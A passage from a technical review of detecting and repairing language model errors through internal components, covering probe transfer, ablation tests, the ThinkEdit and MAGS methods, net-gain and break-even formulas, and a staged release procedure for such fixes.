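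Error detection can also transfer where repair does not. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes on types of error left out of their training, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case. But replacing the corrupted value in the reasoning helped most with wrong units, and did more harm than good on errors where a percentage had the wrong base. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a general direction in activation space predicted truthfulness across domains, but steering along it lowered the paper's measure of truthfulness by an average of 0.07. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised it by an average of 0.05.

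One reason error detectors may work across domains is that different faults can produce the same symptom. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe could often recover the right answer from the model's final layer even when the model had written a wrong one. A detector that picks up this mismatch could catch many kinds of error without identifying their causes. A detector may also rely on something the prompts have in common. *Rift* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC when testing a lie detector across geography, science and history, but notes that the detector may have learned the template used to elicit the lies.

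Conversely, a detector can fail even when the domains share a cause of errors. A component may be equally active on right and wrong answers, and cause errors only when another component is too weak to outweigh it. Its activity would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a detector would not use it. The shared cause may also account for most errors in one domain but few in another, where the detector would miss errors with other causes.

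### An ablation test for a shared cause

To decide between these explanations, researchers need to alter components chosen in one domain and count the errors this repairs in another. The alteration must first repair errors in its own domain. Altering hallucination neurons does not do so in the available tests, so its failure to repair errors elsewhere is weak evidence about whether domains share causes.

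Researchers should choose the components by their measured effects on right and wrong answers, not by a detector's weights. They should remove correlated neurons both together and one at a time. They should then measure repair and breakage for every pair of domains, with matched random controls, and train a detector on the same failures for comparison. If the repair works in its own domain, they could read the results as follows.

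| Detector works in the new domain | Ablation repairs errors in the new domain | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | At least some errors share a cause |
| Yes | No | The errors share a symptom but have different causes |
| No | Yes | Some errors share a cause, but the detector relied on something else |
| No | No | The causes differ, or the shared cause is rare in the new domain |

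The experiment should include legal and science questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, because the errors may come from how the model handles written options rather than from the subject.

The heads that Li and colleagues shortlisted are a better starting point than hallucination neurons, since removing those heads does correct errors. Training a detector on their activity and testing it on the same held-out tasks would show whether it fails to predict errors on the tasks where removing the heads fails to correct them.

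## Deciding whether to deploy a component-level fix

A fix can repair errors on a new task and still lower accuracy there, because it may also break answers that were right. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model was wrong before the fix. Deciding whether to deploy a fix therefore requires knowing, for each task it will affect, the model's error rate, the share of wrong answers the fix corrects and the share of right answers it breaks.

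### The net gain in accuracy

Let $e$ be the share of answers that the unaltered model gets wrong, $R$ the repair rate and $K$ the breakage rate. With the fix, the model is right on a share $R$ of its former errors and on all but a share $K$ of its former successes, so its accuracy becomes $eR + (1-e)(1-K)$. Its accuracy before was $1-e$. The difference is the net gain:

$$G = eR - (1-e)K$$

Suppose a fix repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. If the model gets 40% of answers wrong, the fix repairs 12 answers in every 100 and breaks 1.2, so accuracy rises by 10.8 percentage points. If the model gets only 5% wrong, the fix repairs 1.5 in every 100 and breaks 1.9, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

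The gain is zero when the error rate is $e^* = K/(R+K)$, which is 6.25% in this example. Below this break-even rate, the fix breaks more right answers than it repairs errors. Weaker transfer raises the break-even rate, because the fix repairs fewer errors on the new task or breaks more right answers.

| Repair rate | Break-even error rate, 2% breakage | Break-even error rate, 4% breakage |
|---|---|---|
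| 30% | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| 15% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 7.5% | 21.1% | 34.8% |
| 3% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

In the invented transfer experiment described earlier, a fix to heads chosen on task A repaired 30% of the errors on A but only 12.5% of those on B. If the fix also broke 2% of the right answers on each task, it would break even at an error rate of 6.25% on A and 13.8% on B. A model with a 10% error rate on both tasks would therefore gain accuracy on A and lose it on B.

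When a model makes few errors, the decision depends mainly on the breakage rate, and small breakage rates are hard to measure. At an error rate of 5% and a repair rate of 30%, the fix helps only if it breaks fewer than 1.6% of right answers. If an experimenter tests 100 right answers and none break, that rules out only breakage rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. About 190 right answers with no breakages would be enough to show that the rate is below 1.6%. If the true breakage rate is 1%, the experimenter needs about 800 right answers, even if the repair rate is known exactly.

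Answers that change from run to run can also distort the calculation. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and answers the other 10 correctly half the time. A typical run has 25 errors. Running the same model again "repairs" 2.5 of them (10%) and "breaks" 2.5 of the 75 right answers (3.3%). At a 25% error rate these cancel, so the predicted gain is correctly zero. But someone who applied the same two rates to a task with a 50% error rate would predict a gain of 3.3 points from a fix that does nothing. Before applying rates from one task to another, the experimenter should subtract the rates that a plain rerun produces.

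The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. New mistakes may be worse than old ones if users have learned which answers to check. If a new mistake is three times as bad as an old one, the breakage rate should be tripled, which raises the break-even rate in the first example from 6.25% to 16.7%.

### Three ways to apply a fix

The developer can choose which prompts a fix affects, and each choice depends on a different kind of transfer.

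| Form of fix | Where it acts | What must hold on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent weight edit | Every prompt | Repairs outweigh breakages across everything the model is used for |
| Triggered by a detector | Prompts or tokens that the detector flags | The repair works, and the detector still finds the errors |
| Limited to one domain | Prompts that a router assigns to the domain | The repair works within the domain, and the router recognises it |

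A permanent edit is the simplest fix to deploy, because the edited model is run exactly like the original. It is also the hardest to justify, because it affects prompts that nobody tested.

### A permanent edit to reasoning models

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) edited open models that DeepSeek had trained to write out their reasoning before answering. These models sometimes reasoned very briefly, and the answers with the shortest reasoning were often less accurate than average, even though one might expect short reasoning on easy questions.

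To find the heads responsible, Sun and colleagues collected each model's answers to 1,000 GSM8K training problems. They compared the residual stream during long reasoning (over 1,000 tokens) with the residual stream during short reasoning (under 100). The difference between the two averages gives a "reasoning length" direction at each layer. They then scored each head by how strongly its average output pointed towards the short end, and edited the heads with the highest scores. If $W$ is the matrix through which a head writes to the residual stream, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

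$$W \leftarrow W\,(I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The edited head can no longer write anything along this direction, whether towards shorter or longer reasoning. The rest of what it writes is unaffected.

The first version of the method edited about 2% of heads, changing 0.1% of the model's parameters. The version Sun and colleagues published in November 2025 edited about 4% of heads, changing 0.2% of parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after the larger edit, from the Hugging Face model card for *ThinkEdit-deepseek-qwen-32b*.

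| Model | GSM8K (source) | MMLU elementary maths | MATH Level 1 | MATH Level 5 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 93.0 → 95.3 | 95.9 → 98.0 | 96.4 → 96.0 | 91.3 → 91.3 | 91.6 → 91.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 90.8 → 93.8 | 95.1 → 96.6 | 96.3 → 96.4 | 90.3 → 91.0 | 91.5 → 91.9 |
| Llama 8B | 82.3 → 89.4 | 96.0 → 96.2 | 93.5 → 94.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 87.3 → 88.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.2 → 84.6 | 68.5 → 90.7 | 93.0 → 93.7 | 75.5 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 82.2 |

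Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points on GSM8K, the dataset Sun and colleagues used to find the heads, but by only 0.3 points on the three MATH sets. Most of the MATH changes were smaller than the reported spread over ten runs. The smaller edit had similar average gains, 4.5 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on the MATH sets.

The largest gain, 22 points for the 1.5B model on MMLU, came at least partly from following the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Sun and colleagues read the model's answers and found that before the edit it sometimes ignored the multiple-choice options and gave its own answer. The edit made it choose an option more reliably.

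The results on MATH were probably weak because overly short reasoning causes few of the errors on hard problems. A lower error rate doesn't explain them, since the 8B model got 17.7% of GSM8K problems and 14.5% of MATH Level 5 problems wrong, but its net gain equaled 40% of its original errors on GSM8K and only 7% on Level 5. Accuracy on the shortest 5% of its Level 5 answers rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, but a 17-point gain on a twentieth of the answers adds only 0.85 points overall. Even that figure assumes the shortest answers were to the same questions before and after the edit, which is unlikely because the edit changes their length.

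These results make the edit a reasonable candidate for school mathematics, with little sign of harm on harder problems. They give little evidence about the edit's effect in general use, because all five benchmarks are mathematical. Sun and colleagues left the phrase "Please reason step by step" out of their prompts, so a developer should check whether adding it would lengthen the short answers without the edit.

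### The same direction in two models

Before editing any weights, Sun and colleagues steered the models by adding the reasoning length direction to the residual stream at every layer. Steering towards longer reasoning lengthened the reasoning in both models, but on 200 GSM8K problems it raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10% and lowered the 1.5B model's by about 10%. On 140 MATH Level 5 problems, longer reasoning gave no reliable benefit, and too much of it often reduced accuracy.

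The two models come from different families (Llama and Qwen), so size may not explain the difference. Either way, a developer who had tested only the 8B model would have expected steering to help both.

The result also depended on the form of the intervention. The weight edit raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.4 points, although steering along the same direction had lowered it. Steering adds the same vector for every prompt, while the effect of the edit depends on what the selected heads would otherwise have output. Developers therefore need to test the exact intervention that users will receive, even if they have found the right direction or heads.

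### A correction that helps only on failures

Some interventions repair many errors but would help little if applied to every prompt. For example, Hu and colleagues repaired 13 of 27 failures, which came from only 21 original questions, by shifting one attention block's output. The shift had no clear average benefit over all rewordings, and they conclude that they found a local effect in a subset of cases, "not a generally beneficial intervention".

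The earlier exploratory data suggest why the average effect was so small. Some rewordings had reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and others had increased it. Shifting the block's output towards its value on the original question tended to undo either change. On correct answers, the intervention's effect score was +0.38 logits where the rewording had reduced the preference and −0.40 where it had increased it. The two groups were about the same size (154 and 160 rewordings), so the effects nearly cancelled.

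The possible gain was also small because the model made few errors. It failed on 27 of the 621 rewordings (4.3%), so repairing 13 of those failures would add at most 2.1 percentage points to its accuracy. A fix that also broke 13 of the 594 correct answers (2.2%) would cancel that gain.

Hu and colleagues' follow-up experiment is useful to developers who lack the model's activity on the original question and might want to use corrections from other questions instead. The researchers presented the answer options in four different orders and found 37 failures.

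| Source of the correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The same question in its original wording | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

The denominators for the last three rows are larger because the researchers tried four corrections of each kind per failure. Among the substitutes, corrections from questions with the same correct letter worked best, but selecting them requires already knowing the answer.

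Hu and colleagues stored the block's output on each question in its original answer order, then inserted it after reordering the options. This turned 368 of 1,585 right answers (23%) wrong. The stored activity often pushed the model towards the letter that had been correct in the old order. These changes were typically about five times as large as the matched corrections, which may explain some of the errors, but a developer who reused stored activity would be making the same large changes.

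### Triggering a fix with a detector

A detector can limit a fix to cases where an error is likely. Let $h$ be the share of errors that the detector flags and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the fix works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers, the net gain is

$$G = e\,h\,R - (1-e)\,f\,K$$

The table compares applying the fix only to answers a detector flags with applying it everywhere, again assuming that the fix repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. The useful detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while the useless detector flags 10% of each.

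| Error rate | Fix applied everywhere | Useful detector | Useless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +10.8 points | +7.1 points | +1.1 points |
| 20% | +4.4 points | +3.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 5% | −0.4 points | +0.7 points | −0.04 points |
| 2% | −1.4 points | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

The useful detector makes the fix worthwhile at low error rates, but at high error rates it reduces the gain by missing errors. The useless detector shrinks the gain or loss without changing its sign, so it cannot make a harmful fix helpful. The neuron-based detectors described earlier were close to useless in new domains, where they did little better than chance. Even with a good detector, the formula may be too optimistic, because the correct answers the detector flags are probably ones the model was unsure about, and the fix can more easily make those wrong.

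A detector can also rank answers well and still trigger too often. Hu and colleagues built a risk score for reworded questions from a general knowledge benchmark and applied it unchanged to ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. Its AUROC on ReClor was 0.93, but it predicted failures on 10.0% of rewordings when the true rate was 2.5%. A developer who set the trigger by predicted probability would intervene on many more correct answers than intended. The uncertainty trigger in Test-time Correction of Reasoning also often missed errors.

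### Manifold-Guided Attention Steering

In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (MAGS), Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) combined a detector and a correction within the same attention heads. They sampled up to eight solutions to each training problem and kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head, they subtracted its average output over the right solutions to a problem from its average over the wrong ones, then found the few directions that best captured these differences across problems. Comparing solutions to the same problem helps remove the effects of its topic and difficulty.

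While the model writes, MAGS measures how far each monitored head's output $a$ has moved from its average on right solutions, $\mu$, along those directions. If $B$ is the matrix whose rows are the directions, the score is

$$d = \lVert B(a - \mu)\rVert^2$$

When the score exceeds a threshold, MAGS removes some or all of the movement along those directions:

$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha\, B^{\top}B(a - \mu)$$

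Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal, and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of the targeted part of the head's output. The rest of the output stays the same, so this is a much smaller change than ablation. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues monitored only one to three heads in their experiments.

The threshold is a percentile of the scores on correct solutions, so some tokens in correct solutions will exceed it by design. At the 99th percentile, for example, each monitored head would trigger on about three tokens of a typical 300-token correct solution. The method reduces interference with correct answers but doesn't eliminate it.

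The table shows the results and the data on which the researchers fitted the directions.

| Benchmark | Directions fitted on | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Gemma-4-E4b, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Math-Instruct | 47.8% → 53.0% | 61.4% → 64.8% |
| GSM8K | GSM8K training set | 86.0% → 86.7% | 89.9% → 91.3% |
| HumanEval (coding) | APPS | 56.1% → 60.4% | 56.0% → 60.4% |
| MBPP (coding) | APPS | 56.2% → 57.4% | 58.7% → 60.4% |

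All eight changes are gains, though most are small. On HumanEval, 4.3 points is a net gain of only seven problems out of 164. Even the largest gain, for Llama on MATH-500, has a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points if the two runs are treated as independent. That gain is probably also somewhat inflated, because the main result matches the best of six settings the researchers list having tried on MATH-500, with accuracies from 49.2% to 53.0%.

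In the coding experiments, the researchers fitted the directions on APPS and tested them on two other benchmarks, but they chose the fitting data to match each benchmark. They did not test directions fitted on school mathematics on competition problems, or directions fitted on mathematics on code, and they describe transfer between tasks within a domain as an open question. MAGS is therefore a promising design for a fix in a known domain, but there is not yet evidence that a single fitted version would help across domains.

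Intervening all the time can reduce accuracy, as the other methods in the comparison show. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which shifts selected heads in a fixed direction at every token, lowered Gemma's HumanEval accuracy from 56.0% to 46.3% but raised Llama's from 56.1% to 57.3%. At its highest strength, it cut Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 to between 21% and 31%. MAGS avoided these losses, but it differs from ITI in both its correction and its trigger, so the comparison does not show how much the trigger contributed.

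### Limiting a fix to one domain

If a fix works in one domain and nobody has shown that it transfers, the developer can restrict it to that domain. Suppose 10% of a model's prompts are long calculations. The model gets 40% of these wrong, and the fix repairs its usual 30% of errors and breaks its usual 2% of correct answers. On the other 90% of prompts, the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the fix repairs 5% of errors and still breaks 2% of correct answers.

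| Where the fix applies | Gain from calculations | Loss on other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | +1.08 points | −1.49 points | −0.41 points |
| Calculations only, perfect router | +1.08 points | 0 | +1.08 points |
| Calculations only, imperfect router | +0.97 points | −0.07 points | +0.90 points |

The imperfect router misses 10% of the calculations and wrongly applies the fix to 5% of other prompts, but it still keeps most of the benefit. This is one advantage over an error detector, because recognising that a prompt asks for a calculation is usually much easier than predicting whether the model will get it wrong.

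A developer can limit a weight edit in the same way by keeping both the original and edited versions of the changed weights. For an edit like ThinkEdit's, this means storing a second copy of only the selected heads' output matrices. The developer must then decide how to handle mixed prompts, such as a legal question that includes a sum, and should test those separately.

### A release procedure

The following procedure applies to all three forms of fix.

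1. **State the scope.** Before testing, record the model version, number format, prompt templates, decoding settings and tasks for which the fix is intended. Include the strength of the intervention and any trigger threshold. Users and other developers should treat everything outside this list as untested.

2. **Test on held-out tasks and formats.** Choose the components, strength and threshold on the source task, then freeze them. Include at least one target with the same problems in a new format, and one that needs a different calculation. Measure the error, repair and breakage rates for each target, with a matched random control. Deploy the fix on a task only if the confidence interval for its net gain lies above zero, or limit the scope to tasks that meet this condition.

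3. **Look for breakage in unrelated abilities.** A component blamed for errors on one task may also be needed on others, as the ablations by Li and Subramani showed. For a starting list of tests, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, evaluated edited models on world knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and safety. Confidence also needs checking, because Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that edits to a model's knowledge can make its probabilities too low for its accuracy. A fix can also improve one quality of an answer and worsen another. When Li, Guruprasad and colleagues used ITI on a model that designs molecules, the share of valid molecules rose from 50.4% to 57.8%, but the molecules' predicted binding to the target protein became weaker.

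4. **Compare the fix with cheaper alternatives.** These include a clearer instruction, a second attempt, or a calculator for arithmetic. If a reworded prompt repairs as many errors, it is usually the better choice, because the developer can remove it easily and see what it does.

5. **Release to a small share of users and monitor the results.** Run the unaltered model on a random sample of the same prompts and have people check only the cases where the final answers differ. Suppose the answers differ on 400 of 10,000 prompts. Reviewers find that the fixed model is right on 180, the original on 120, and neither on 100. The net gain is 60 answers, or 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. For a triggered fix, also record how often the trigger fires, since a sudden change may mean that the prompts have moved away from those used in testing. Decide in advance what result would lead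 to withdrawal.

6. **Retest after any update.** This includes further training, a new number format, a changed system prompt and a move to another model. Further training can change how a model uses its components. When Li and Subramani followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through its initial training, the share of important components that recurred from one example to the next was highest early on and then declined. An update may also reduce the errors that the fix was meant to repair. If the error rate falls below the break-even rate, the developer should remove the fix even if the components still work as before.
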